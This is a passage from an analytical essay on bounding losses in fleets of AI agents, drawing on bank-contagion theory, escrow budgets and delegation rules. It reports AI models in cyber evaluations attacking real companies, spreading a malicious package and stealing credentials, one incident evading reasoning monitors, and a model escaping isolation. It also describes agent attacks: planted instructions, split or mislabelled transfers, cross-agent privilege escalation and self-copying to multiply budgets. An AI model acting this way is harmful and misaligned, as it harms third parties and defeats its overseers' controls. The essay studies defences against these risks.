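1. An agent proposes an action. The runtime works out what type of action it is from the tool and the request, and ignores the agent's own description. If the type is unclear, the runtime assumes the most expensive type that fits.
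2. A pricing service sets the charge, which is the loss that such an action stays below in 95 per cent of cases. For these purchases, it is 52 per cent of the price.
3. The runtime adds the charge to what the agent, its workflow and the whole firm have already reserved or spent. If any of these totals would exceed its budget, the runtime refuses the action.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all the accounts. It checks and reserves in a single indivisible operation, so two agents cannot claim the same remaining money.
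5. If the action goes through, the reservation becomes permanent. If the agent cancels or successfully reverses the action, the runtime gives the charge back.

A purchase of 15,000 dollars therefore uses 7,800 dollars of the budget. The firm's 250,000-dollar tolerance covers 32 such purchases, and the runtime refuses the next one. On average, those 32 purchases lose 120,000 dollars, or 48 per cent of the tolerance, as in the simulation. The rest is a safety margin, because the ledger reserves enough for almost every purchase to go badly, which hardly ever happens if the losses are independent.

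The ledger blocks some useful purchases. It let through all the routine purchases before the burst, but only 14 per cent of those during it, and almost none afterwards until the budget was renewed. Mohammadi could restore 93 per cent of the later purchases by letting an approver authorise a limited number of extra ones, which added 75,000 dollars of exposure. When one workflow went rogue and used up the common budget, only 48 per cent of another workflow's purchases went through. Limiting each workflow to 60 per cent of the budget raised this to 89 per cent.

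The ledger also stops an attacker from getting around the purchase limit with many small orders. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the limit. The local limits let all of it through, but the ledger stopped the transfer at $459,000 because the pieces used up the same budget as one large order would.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger limits the sum of the charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are high enough. When Mohammadi halved them, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 32 per cent of runs. Charges four times too high were safe, but only 5 per cent of the proposed spending went through. An owner who is unsure should still set them too high, because refused purchases are easy to notice, while a charge that is too low goes unnoticed until losses occur.

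A charge can be too low if the ledger records the wrong type for an action. In one test, colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which have a lower charge. They moved 1.0 million dollars, and the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 77 per cent of runs. The runtime identifies actions itself to prevent this, so the protection depends on how good its list of action types is.

Losses on many purchases can also grow at the same time. In another test, the price jump made every agent buy and also lowered the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent. A purchase in the burst then lost 75 per cent of its price on average, but the ledger still charged 52 per cent. Each dollar of budget spent in the burst therefore represented 1.44 dollars of losses, compared with 0.48 at other times, so the fleet exceeds its tolerance once the burst uses more than about 54 per cent of the budget.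 This happened in 59 per cent of runs, while the ledger showed the fleet safely within its limit.

Raising the charges during a burst helps only if the runtime detects the burst almost immediately. With a five-step delay, the fleet still exceeded its tolerance in 39 per cent of runs, and a ten-step delay was as bad as never detecting the burst. At 2.5 purchases per step, even a full budget lasts only about a dozen steps.

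A firm that wants certainty can charge the full price of every purchase against the budget. Total losses then stay within the limit however correlated they are, as long as no purchase can lose more than it cost. But the budget would cover only 16 median purchases instead of 32.

### Equal shares without communication

The ledger needs a running total for the whole fleet, so it is not a local rule. The local alternative is to divide the 250,000 dollars in advance, giving each agent a budget of 5,000 dollars for the day. Each agent's runtime then needs no information about the other 49. If the charges are right, this is as safe as the ledger.

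Equal shares are much less useful than the ledger, which would allow 32 median purchases from the same total budget. The median purchase has a charge of 7,800 dollars, so under equal shares the agent's runtime refuses it even if no other agent has bought anything. The largest purchase an agent can make is about 9,600 dollars.

Most of the money also goes unused on a day without a price jump. Each agent proposes an average of 0.5 purchases on such a day, so about 30 of the 50 agents propose nothing and leave their combined 150,000 dollars unspent. Giving the busiest agents larger shares would help if the firm knew in advance which agents would be busy. With 1,000 agents, the equal share falls to 250 dollars, too little for almost any purchase.

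One advantage of equal shares over limits on contagion is that they add up to a cap on total losses. If a hundred companies each hold the losses from their own agents to 250,000 dollars, together they lose at most 25 million, however their agents are connected. Resilience does not add up this way, because linking two resilient networks can make them fragile. But the total is reliable only if every loss is charged to somebody, and harm that two companies' agents cause jointly might not appear in either company's accounts.

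### Moving unused shares

Database designers use a method called escrow to put idle shares to use without giving up the limit. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, explain it with a counter that stands at 40 and must never fall below 10, which leaves 30 rights to subtract one. If three data centres hold ten rights each, each can subtract up to ten without contacting the others, and the counter cannot fall below 10. A centre that runs out can request unused rights from another.

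These transfers are safe even if messages arrive late. Only the current holder can use a right or give it away, so each centre's record includes everything that has reduced its own stock. The record may not yet include rights that another centre has sent, but this can only make the centre undercount the rights it can use.

In the purchasing fleet, an agent that has a 5,000-dollar budget but needs 7,800 could get the other 2,800 from an agent with nothing to buy. The second agent keeps 2,200, and the shares still add up to 250,000. Only the two agents' runtimes have to communicate, and neither needs the fleet's total. On a quiet day, equal shares with transfers should therefore work almost as well as the ledger. In a burst, the spare budget soon runs out, as it does with the ledger, and what remains may be scattered in small amounts over many agents.

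Agents that spend from a common pool have to coordinate to be sure of staying within its limit. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, show that operations can run without coordination if and only if valid results reached separately can always be merged into another valid result. Withdrawals from a bank account fail this test because each can be valid alone while together they overdraw the account, just as two agents with a common budget of 10 could spend 12 between them in the earlier example. Deposits pass because no combination of them can make the balance negative. Escrow avoids the problem with withdrawals by splitting the account first, so that agents have to coordinate only when they move money between the parts.

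Coordination is slow over long distances. Bailis and colleagues calculated that databases in Virginia and Oregon can agree on at most 12 conflicting transactions per second, and databases at eight sites around the world on just over 2. That is too slow for a large online shop, but the purchasing fleet makes only about 125 purchases in its whole burst. A shared ledger is therefore usually practical for rare and expensive actions. Escrow is most useful when actions are fast or connections are unreliable.

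### Lost connections and late payments

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, apply escrow to AI agents that pass parts of a budget to one another. They prove that when groups of agents lose contact, a unit of budget not yet assigned to any one group cannot safely remain available to all of them. A group cannot tell whether another has already spent the unit, so if every group may spend it, the total can exceed the limit. While cut off, a group can therefore spend only the budget already assigned to it alone.

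Returning unused budget is also risky. For example, agents A and B are each allowed one payment. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The controlling software eventually assumes that A has failed and returns A's unused allowance to the pool, and B spends it. Then A's original request goes through. The agents have made three payments with permission for two, although each step seemed reasonable at the time.

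Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping a payment charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened. The software releases the amount only if the payment gateway confirms that it never accepted the request and also blocks it from going through later. Without such proof, the amount stays frozen or the owner writes it off. This kept the total within its limit in every crash, repeated message and lost connection that the researchers tested. However, a few lost replies can freeze part of the budget for a long time. The method also requires knowing the maximum cost of each action in advance, so it cannot give a firm limit when a supplier can charge more than it quoted.

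### One message, most of the fleet

The burst simulation assumes that one event makes many agents act alike. To check whether this is realistic, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for agents. In one, agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84 per cent of the agents took the same type of external action, such as making a payment or deleting something, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48 per cent. In the other, the action depended much more on the task than on which agent was doing it.

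The 84 per cent may overstate the danger for a current fleet. The benchmark with planted instructions dates from 2024, and newer models follow such instructions much less often. The analysis also sorted actions into broad types, so it may have counted some agents that sent a message because their own task required one. But halving even the lowest figure would still leave a quarter of the fleet.

The bank theorem does not apply here because it covers only small shocks, and most of the fleet may fail at the start. If 84 per cent of the agents obey the planted instruction directly, stopping all contagion can save only the remaining 16 per cent.

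Fixed shares still work even if every agent obeys the instruction. But the instruction may also reduce recoveries, and then the shares are safe only if the runtime charges each purchase at its full price.

### Why a larger fleet does not dilute the risk

If all the agents run on one model, a flaw in it can act as a shared trigger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* contains a theorem about how bad this can get. Suppose that with probability $p$ in each period, a flaw in the shared model costs every agent an amount $M$ at once. Each agent also has losses of its own, which are independent of the others' and average $\mu$. The theorem concerns the average loss per agent in the worst periods, for example the worst 1 per cent. If $1-\tau$ is the share of periods that count as the worst and $p$ is no larger than that share, this average approaches

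$$\frac{M p}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

as the number of agents grows. The agents' own losses average out, because in a large fleet some agents have a bad day while others have a good one. The flaw's cost does not average out, because it hits everyone in the same period.

For example, suppose the shared flaw strikes in 0.5 per cent of periods and costs each agent 10,000 dollars, while the agents' own losses average 100 dollars. The flaw then strikes in half of the worst 1 per cent of periods, and the average loss in those periods is 5,100 dollars per agent, however large the fleet is. If each agent had a separate flaw of the same size and probability, that average would fall towards 150 dollars as the fleet grew.

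The loss of 5,100 dollars is per agent, so the total is 255,000 dollars for 50 agents and 5.1 million for 1,000. The problem is therefore worse than the per-agent figure suggests for an owner who can tolerate only a fixed total loss.

However, the theorem assumes that $M$ stays the same as the fleet grows. With fixed shares, each agent can lose at most the firm's tolerance divided by the number of agents, so $M$ shrinks as the fleet grows and the total loss never exceeds the tolerance. The theorem therefore shows that adding agents does not make the fleet safer, but it doesn't show that limits on each agent are useless.

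Some permissions cannot be divided into shares. For example, an agent either can or cannot delete the customer database. Nagaraj and Lee find two ways to lower the risk that the shared flaw causes irreversible harm of this kind. The owner can make the harmful action less likely when the flaw takes effect, ideally by removing the permission, or can move some agents to a model without the flaw. Under their formula, moving half of the exposed agents reduces this part of the risk as much as halving the extra chance of harm that the flaw gives each agent.

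Using different models may not be enough if the agents copy each other. In an extension of the theorem, each agent's loss also includes a fraction $\lambda$ of the other agents' average loss. This multiplies the fleet's average loss by $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the average doubles when $\lambda$ is 0.5. A constant amount of copying makes losses larger but not less predictable. But if agents copy more under stress, even a fleet with no shared model can have a shared risk. If losses average 100 dollars before copying, a rise in $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.6 doubles every agent's average loss at once, from 125 to 250 dollars.

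Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. This suggests models copy less than people in normal conditions. Nobody has yet tested whether they copy more under stress.

### Fire sales

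Banks can also harm each other through fire sales, the forced sales mentioned earlier. When one institution's sales lower the price of an asset, everyone else who holds it loses money, and some of them have to sell too. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Archegos Capital, a hedge fund that had bet on the media company ViacomCBS with borrowed money. When the share price fell in March 2021, the fund was forced to sell, which made the fall much worse.

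Agents that trade in the same market could affect each other in this way. If the purchasing fleet's orders push the supplier's price up further, the rise may prompt other companies' agents to buy. Limits on messages would not stop this, because the agents don't message each other.

Spreading investments over several assets can make a fire sale worse if it leaves every institution with a similar portfolio. Detering and colleagues found that this produced larger cascades, except in systems with plenty of capital, where spreading helped even though the portfolios became more alike. The system was safest when each institution spread its investments but held a different mix from the others. A fleet whose agents all rely on the same few models has the same weakness as a market of similar portfolios.

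Fire sales and loan losses together can bring down a system that would survive either one alone. In Ritter's example, every bank has capital of 3.5 and every loan has size 1. The banks' weights follow a power law with exponent 3, larger banks hold proportionally more of a single asset, and a bank sells its holding only when it fails. The table shows how much further failure each unit of failed out-weight causes while the cascade is still small.

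| How losses spread | Further failure per unit | Result of a tiny shock |
|---|---|---|
| Loans only | 0.67 | Dies out |
| Asset prices only | 0.57 | Dies out |
| Both | 1.25 | About 29% of banks fail |

If a random 1 per cent of banks fail at the start, the theoretical final share of failed banks is about 31 per cent. In simulations, most small networks had little further damage, but networks of about 4,000 banks or more came close to 31 per cent.

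The system collapses because the same capital has to absorb losses from both failed borrowers and falling asset prices. A bank with 3.5 units of capital can cover three failed borrowers if asset prices hold, but only two if falling prices have already cost it 1 unit.

The remedy is to require capital for both. For loans of size 1, Ritter shows that a system is resilient to the two effects together if each bank's capital is at least

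$$\max\{2,\ \alpha w^{\gamma}\} + \theta x.$$

The first part is the threshold the bank needs against loan losses, with constants slightly above their critical values. In the second part, $x$ is the value of the bank's asset holdings and $\theta$ depends on how strongly sales affect the price.

A simple case shows how large $\theta$ must be. Suppose banks sell the same share of their assets as they have lost of their capital, and that selling all the banks' holdings would lower the price by 10 per cent. If every bank loses a fifth of its capital, the banks sell a fifth of their assets and the price falls by 2 per cent. A bank whose capital for this purpose is 10 per cent of its holdings then loses another fifth of that capital, so each round of losses is as large as the last. With more capital, each round is smaller than the one before. So $\theta$ must exceed 0.1, the fractional fall in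 price if the banks sold all their holdings.

A bank with a required threshold of 7 and assets worth 50 would therefore need 7 against loan losses and slightly more than 5 against fire sales, or just over 12 in total. The bank can calculate this from its own books once a regulator has published the constants. But $\theta$ depends on what all the other institutions hold and on how the market reacts to large sales, and both are hard to estimate before a crisis.

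## What breaks when exposures are hidden?

The capital formula depends on a bank's own loan book, and banks usually know whom they have lent to. An agent's owner, however, often doesn't know everything the agent relies on. Detering and colleagues assume that each bank sees all its exposures, but we can infer from their theorem how far a requirement falls short when some are missing, though they don't state this result themselves.

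### Half the loans missing

Suppose every bank sees only a share $s$ of its loans, perhaps because subsidiaries made the others and never reported them. The visible loans are a random selection, so they are about as large on average as the hidden ones. A bank with in-weight $w$ counts too few borrowers and calculates its threshold as if its in-weight were $sw$:

$$\alpha\,(sw)^{\gamma_c} = s^{\gamma_c}\,\alpha\,w^{\gamma_c}.$$

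The hidden borrowers can still fail, so the bank needs the full threshold but has only a share $s^{\gamma_c}$ of it. If half the loans are hidden and $\gamma_c$ has the Brazilian value of 0.468, this share is 72 per cent, and the bank would have to multiply its threshold by 1.38 to make up the difference.

So far, we have assumed that the regulator publishes the right constants. If it estimates them from the same incomplete loan books, it also underestimates the minimum in-weight by a factor of $s$. Since $\alpha_c$ contains $(w^-_{\min})^{1-\gamma_c}$, $\alpha_c$ is then too low by a factor of $s^{1-\gamma_c}$. This error and the earlier one multiply to exactly $s$, so with half the loans hidden, every threshold is half of what it should be.

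The table shows the effect on a bank that really has 213 borrowers and needs a threshold of 18 at the critical constants.

| Share of loans visible | Threshold, constants from complete data | Correction needed | Threshold, constants from partial data | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | none | 18 | none |
| 90% | 17 | × 1.05 | 16 | × 1.11 |
| 50% | 13 | × 1.38 | 9 | × 2 |
| 25% | 9 | × 1.91 | 4 | × 4 |
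| 10% | 6 | × 2.94 | 2 (the minimum) | × 10 |

Partial data do more harm because the critical threshold is the number of a bank's borrowers that are at least as large as the bank. If half of all loans are missing from everyone's records, the bank finds only half of those borrowers. If a regulator with complete data instead mistakes the bank for one with half as many borrowers, the error is smaller, because such a bank has only 28 per cent fewer borrowers of its own size or larger.

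With half the loans hidden and the right constants, the margin for a random 1 per cent shock would raise this bank's threshold from 13 to 16, still short of the 23 it needs for a shock of that size. In a small network, the shortfall could go unnoticed for years. In the simulations of up to 2,000 banks, even a threshold of 9 for a bank of this size mostly contained such a shock.

### When the largest banks hide the most

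A larger bank has more subsidiaries and more complicated contracts, so it may see a smaller share of its exposures. Suppose a bank with in-weight $w$ sees a share $w^{-0.1}$. A bank with in-weight 10 then sees 79 per cent of its loans, one with in-weight 100 sees 63 per cent, and one with in-weight 1,000 sees 50 per cent.

The visible in-weight is now $w^{0.9}$, so thresholds grow like $w^{0.9 \times 0.468}$, or about $w^{0.42}$. Under the conditions of Theorem 3.10, where the largest borrowers also tend to be the largest lenders, thresholds that grow more slowly than $w^{0.468}$ leave the network non-resilient. Multiplying every threshold by a constant, even a hundred, does not help in the limit of a large network, because for a big enough hub $w^{0.468}$ exceeds any fixed multiple of $w^{0.42}$.

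A regulator who knew how the visible share shrinks could raise the published exponent from 0.468 to 0.52, and thresholds would again grow like $w^{0.468}$. But a regulator who fitted the formula to the incomplete data would publish a lower exponent, about 0.41, because those data make the largest banks look smaller than they are and so make the tail seem lighter.

### One large hidden exposure

A hidden loan can also do harm by being large. A bank with capital of 42 that has unknowingly guaranteed a debt of 50 will fail if that one debtor fails. This makes the guarantee a contagious link, even if the bank has carefully applied the formula to everything else.

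The network can tolerate some links of this kind. Suppose one bank in ten has a single hidden exposure larger than its capital, to a borrower it chose in the same way as its other borrowers. Each failure then causes 0.1 further failures on average through these links alone. To compensate, the other thresholds have to rise by a factor of $1/(1-0.1)$, or about 11 per cent.

If every bank has one such exposure, no threshold is high enough. A chain of hidden exposures runs from any bank to its borrower, then to that borrower's borrower, and so on. In a large network, this chain almost always reaches one of the banks that the initial shock ruined, and the failure travels back along it to the first bank. Likewise, one unnoticed source per agent removes the guarantee for a multi-agent system if each agent always obeys that source.

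A sender budget limits an agent less as more of its influence on others is hidden. If the runtime counts only a share $s$ of that influence, a budget of $b$ allows $b/s$, and the growth factor rises from $qb$ to $qb/s$. With an adoption chance $q$ of one third and a budget $b$ of 2.5, the owner expects a growth factor of 0.83. If half the influence passes through files that the runtime doesn't count, the factor is 1.67, which is above 1, so small errors grow.

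### Where agents' exposures hide

An agent chooses its tools by reading short descriptions. It can't see the tools' code, and the Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to check that the descriptions match it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and found mismatches in 9.93 per cent of the tools. The paper illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Similarly, a file search tool might query cloud storage when its description mentions only local files.

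The share of tools with hidden effects is smaller than 9.93 per cent, because in most of the mismatches the code could do less than described. A few servers also had most of the faulty tools. But if 2 per cent of tools had a hidden effect, spread evenly, an agent with 20 tools would have a one in three chance of using at least one. Hidden effects can arise without an attacker, when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

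Even an accurate description of an agent may reveal little about its exposures. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent. A browser is one line on a permission list, but it exposes the agent to every page it might open and lets it act on any site where it can log in. The agents with the greatest reach may therefore have the shortest lists, which resembles the case in which the largest banks hide the most.

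A shared folder has the same effect. If 200 agents write to it, a reader's list of sources shows one instead of 200. Agents can also bring in other agents to help with a task, and whoever set the limits may not know these helpers exist. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in the supply chain sees the whole system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the user may not know those weaknesses.

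### Permissions borrowed from other agents

An agent can also use permissions it doesn't have by persuading an agent that has them, which is a multi-agent version of the "confused deputy" problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated home. A search agent with no access to the door lock asked an agent that had access to unlock the door, and that agent complied. The attack worked both when the search agent came from an untrustworthy supplier that had given it instructions the user could not see, and when an honest search agent had read a planted instruction.

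Each agent stayed within its own permissions. The search agent only sent a message, and the lock agent only used a tool that its owner had given it. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from combining them.

An agent's real permissions therefore include those of every agent it could persuade, directly or through other agents. Suppose a fleet has 50 agents with four permissions each, and each agent can persuade exactly two others. An auditor who reads one agent's list sees four permissions. Within two steps of persuasion, that agent may reach up to seven agents, counting itself, and 28 permissions. The auditor's list covers only a seventh of that total, and the share gets smaller with each further step.

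Tolerance limits help here if the runtime applies them to requests as well as to information. The lock agent could require confirmation from the resident before it opens the door, no matter which agent asks. The search agent's hidden access would then not be enough to open the door, even if nobody discovered that access.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

A wrong permission map caused real damage in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at the partner company that built the tests had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

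The models attacked real systems in three cases:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
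- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In the bank model's terms, the visible share of outside connections was zero, so no multiplier can correct for it. The security company had a hidden exposure too. Its scanner apparently treated PyPI packages as safe to install, so a stranger's upload was enough to compromise it.

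The exposure was also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records from runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from that set, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. It then searched about 481 million records. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

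The models' mistaken picture of what they were connected to explains only part of the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September, it had concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate picture might therefore not have made the model behave well. Closing the connection would have stopped it anyway, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

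All four incidents involved single agents, so none was a cascade between agents. They show how a limit can fail before any cascade begins, when everybody relies on a description of the network that nobody has checked. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

### What Archegos's lenders could not see

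Hidden positions hurt banks in 2021, when Archegos, the hedge fund from the fire-sale example, collapsed. It had bet on shares through swaps, contracts in which a bank usually buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to the client. Since the banks owned the shares, Archegos did not appear in public records as a large shareholder. It had similar contracts with several banks, and each bank saw only its own.

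On 25 March 2021, Archegos told its lenders that it had positions of about $120 billion and only $9 to 10 billion of its own money left, according to an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss that Credit Suisse's board published. Credit Suisse held a little over $20 billion of these positions, so it had seen only about a sixth of the total. It lost about $5.5 billion in the fire sale, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion.

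The missing information here was different from that in the calculations above. Credit Suisse knew that it was exposed to Archegos, but not how many others would have to sell the same shares at the same time. A capital rule that counts borrowers would not have revealed this, even if the bank's own records were complete. The rule could still have limited the consequences, and no lender failed because of the losses. The equivalent for agents would be several companies each giving the same outside agent a modest budget, without knowing that it is making the same bet for all of them.

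Archegos also hid its positions deliberately. In 2024, a New York jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in a case that involved lying to the banks about the firm's holdings.

### Intervening before the whole network is visible

A regulator may have to act while much of the network is still unknown. *Control of Interbank Contagion Under Partial Information* (Amini, Minca and Sulem, 2015) models this problem. In the model, links between banks become visible only as the contagion spreads, and a lender of last resort with a limited budget decides at each stage which banks to rescue. The best policy depends on what the cascade has revealed so far and how much money is left.

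In one numerical result for highly connected systems, it was better to step up rescues of peripheral banks than of core banks, contrary to the usual advice to protect the largest institutions first. Adding connections also raised the system's value at first, because they financed more projects, and then lowered it as contagion became the greater problem.

An operator whose agents have started to go wrong is in a similar position. Each new misled agent reveals a connection, and the operator can pause or check only so many agents at a time. But pausing an agent takes far fewer resources than rescuing a bank, so the operator can pause some agents that turn out not to have been misled. This can supplement a local limit but not replace it, because it needs somebody who can see failures across the fleet and react faster than they spread.

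### Splitting one node into many

If a rule charges each node separately, an owner might try to pay less by turning one node into several. The bank formula resists this. Suppose a bank divides its borrowers equally among $k$ subsidiaries, each with an in-weight of $w/k$. Their thresholds add up to

$$k\,\alpha\left(\frac{w}{k}\right)^{\gamma_c} = k^{\,1-\gamma_c}\,\alpha\,w^{\gamma_c}.$$

With loans of equal size, total required capital rises by the same factor, which is 3.4 for ten subsidiaries and the Brazilian exponent. The bank with 213 borrowers needed a threshold of 18, while ten subsidiaries with 21 borrowers each need 6 apiece, or 60 in total. If each subsidiary instead takes a tenth of every loan, it still has all 213 borrowers, and the total requirement is the same as before the split. Splitting doesn't reduce the bank's required capital in either case.

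A borrower that splits can still weaken its lenders. The bank in the earlier example had lent 126 to 21 borrowers and needed capital of 42. If the borrower that owes it 30 splits into ten companies that owe 3 each, the bank seems to have 30 borrowers and an average loan of 4.2. Its threshold rises from 7 to 8, but its required capital falls to about 34. The ten companies may still fail together and cost the bank 30, which would leave it with capital of about 4 instead of 12. The Basel rule on connected counterparties exists for such cases, but it works only if the bank knows the companies are connected.

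This kind of splitting is easy for agents. An attacker who runs three of the purchasing agent's ten sources can get past the agent's tolerance limit alone. The runtime should therefore count owners rather than accounts, and it needs a way to verify ownership.

### Dividing budgets among copies

An agent can get around a fixed per-agent budget by copying itself. If every agent may spend 5,000 dollars and one starts nine copies, the ten can spend 50,000. In general, $k$ agents have $k$ times the budget of one, whereas the bank formula would have required a larger buffer. Sender budgets have the same weakness, because ten misled copies can influence ten times as many recipients as one.

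The remedy is to make an agent's copies share its budget. Zhu and Wang require a delegate's budget and permissions to lie within those of the agent that created it. Checking each delegate separately is not enough, since nine delegates could each receive the full 5,000 dollars and still pass. Their combined budgets must also fit within their parent's. A theorem in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states that if each agent's own costs plus the budgets of its direct delegates never exceed its own budget, the whole tree of agents cannot use more than the first agent received.

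The proof starts with agents that have no delegates, whose spending stays within their own budgets. An agent one level up has set aside enough for itself and all its delegates, so its whole branch stays within its budget too. Repeating this step up to the first agent shows that the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget. The rule is local because each agent's runtime only has to check one sum. When the tree is known in advance, software can check all the sums before any model runs.

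Agents can overspend even when a budget is divided correctly among them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested a chain of three agents on 50 research topics, and the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. That overshoot may be tolerable for tokens, but to prevent it for payments, the runtime would have to reserve the money before each action, as in the shared ledger.

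Permissions are harder to share because they can't be added up. If a single deletion does the harm, ten copies with permission to delete a database are about as dangerous as one, but an attacker has ten agents to try. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that a delegate receive only those permissions that both its parent and its own role allow. It would also limit the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible effects and the total potential damage across the whole chain, and these limits could only get tighter along it. The infrastructure tracks usage, so an agent cannot loosen its limits by delegating.

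All these rules apply only within the runtime. When an agent delegates work to another company through A2A, the new delegate's budget comes from someone else's account. Unless the two companies agree to share one total, the first company's tree looks complete but omits the outside delegate's branch.

### Measuring exposure instead of asking for it

The most direct remedy is for the runtime to record what agents rely on, so that nobody has to trust an account from the agent or its supplier. Ji and colleagues built such a system, which draws a graph of users, agents, tools and databases and adds an arrow whenever information passes between them. Before a tool runs, the system checks whether the path that led to it matches a forbidden pattern. For example, it can block a sensitive action if unverified outside content led to it, even if that content passed through several agents first. None of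 the attacks in their tests succeeded.

The main drawback is that somebody has to label every tool in advance by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive that is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. Ji and colleagues often lacked the internal specifications for this, so a language model proposed the labels and people checked them. The system allows any action that no pattern matches, so harmful actions can get through gaps in the rules. A stricter default would close those gaps but would also interrupt more legitimate work.

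Their system also assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, an assumption that Shi and colleagues question. If a weather tool secretly contacts an analytics service, the runtime detects the call to the tool but not the tool's call to the analytics service. Running the tool inside a sealed environment and logging its network traffic would reveal the second call. This is possible for software on the owner's machines, but not for a service that another company runs.

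Records of an agent's behaviour should also not depend on the agent's own account of it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. A plain log of outside connections would have been hard for the agent's reasoning to distort.

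Even a perfect log covers only the connections that agents have used, so owners also need to look for unused ones. In Anthropic's tests, such a log would have shown no outside traffic until a model found the open connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. This takes time, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible. Models can also create new connections during a test, so a map that was right at the start can become wrong. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a properly isolated test by exploiting a flaw that nobody had known about.

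### Charging unknown tools at the worst case

An owner who cannot measure an agent's exposure can assume the worst, as the shared ledger did for actions of unclear type. For example, if the owner believes that at least half of the agent's sources are visible, doubling the threshold is enough, provided the hidden sources are similar to the visible ones.

The figure of one half is hard to justify, because a lower bound on the visible share is a claim about exposures nobody has seen. For a browser tool, no useful bound exists. Treating such a tool as exposed to everything would in effect ban it, and general-purpose tools make up half of downloads. A more practical version accepts that the agent may read anything and restricts what it can do afterwards. For instance, once an agent has opened an unknown web page, the runtime could block its payments until somebody has checked them.

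High charges also give suppliers a reason to disclose their tools' connections. A tool whose supplier has documented its connections and let someone inspect the code would use less of the agent's budget than an unknown one. But a discount based on the declaration alone would reward suppliers for leaving connections out, so it should depend on the inspection. Some safe tools will still carry high charges because their suppliers are small and cannot afford an audit.

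### Registers and duties to disclose

Public registers could help where no single runtime can monitor both ends of a connection. Stein's survey, which was partly a trial of this idea with the UK's financial authorities, found that the number of servers with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator could use such a trend to decide which companies to question, or to notice that many firms depend on the same tool.

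These data are not enough to calculate anyone's limit. They leave out companies' private tools and include download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A download also doesn't show whether an agent ever used the tool. Stein notes that the method cannot track what agents do with general-purpose tools and will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. That may happen soon, since the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their code rose from 6 to 62 per cent in thirteen months.

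A register also contains any errors in what suppliers declare. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found 3,449 cases in which an input's description did not match its real meaning, and 3,093 tools with no description of what they return. Repeated tool names were the most common fault, with 7,894 cases. If two tools have the same name, a permission for one might let an agent use the other. Shi and colleagues suggest that registries check descriptions against the code before they list a tool. This would catch many honest mistakes, but a supplier can still change the code on its own server after the tool is listed.

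A legal duty to disclose would cover suppliers that ignore voluntary registers. Suppliers would lose some commercial secrecy, and a complete public map of which agents can reach which systems would also help attackers. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, and they would suit the bank formula because its published constants can be set using only a count of each node's connections.

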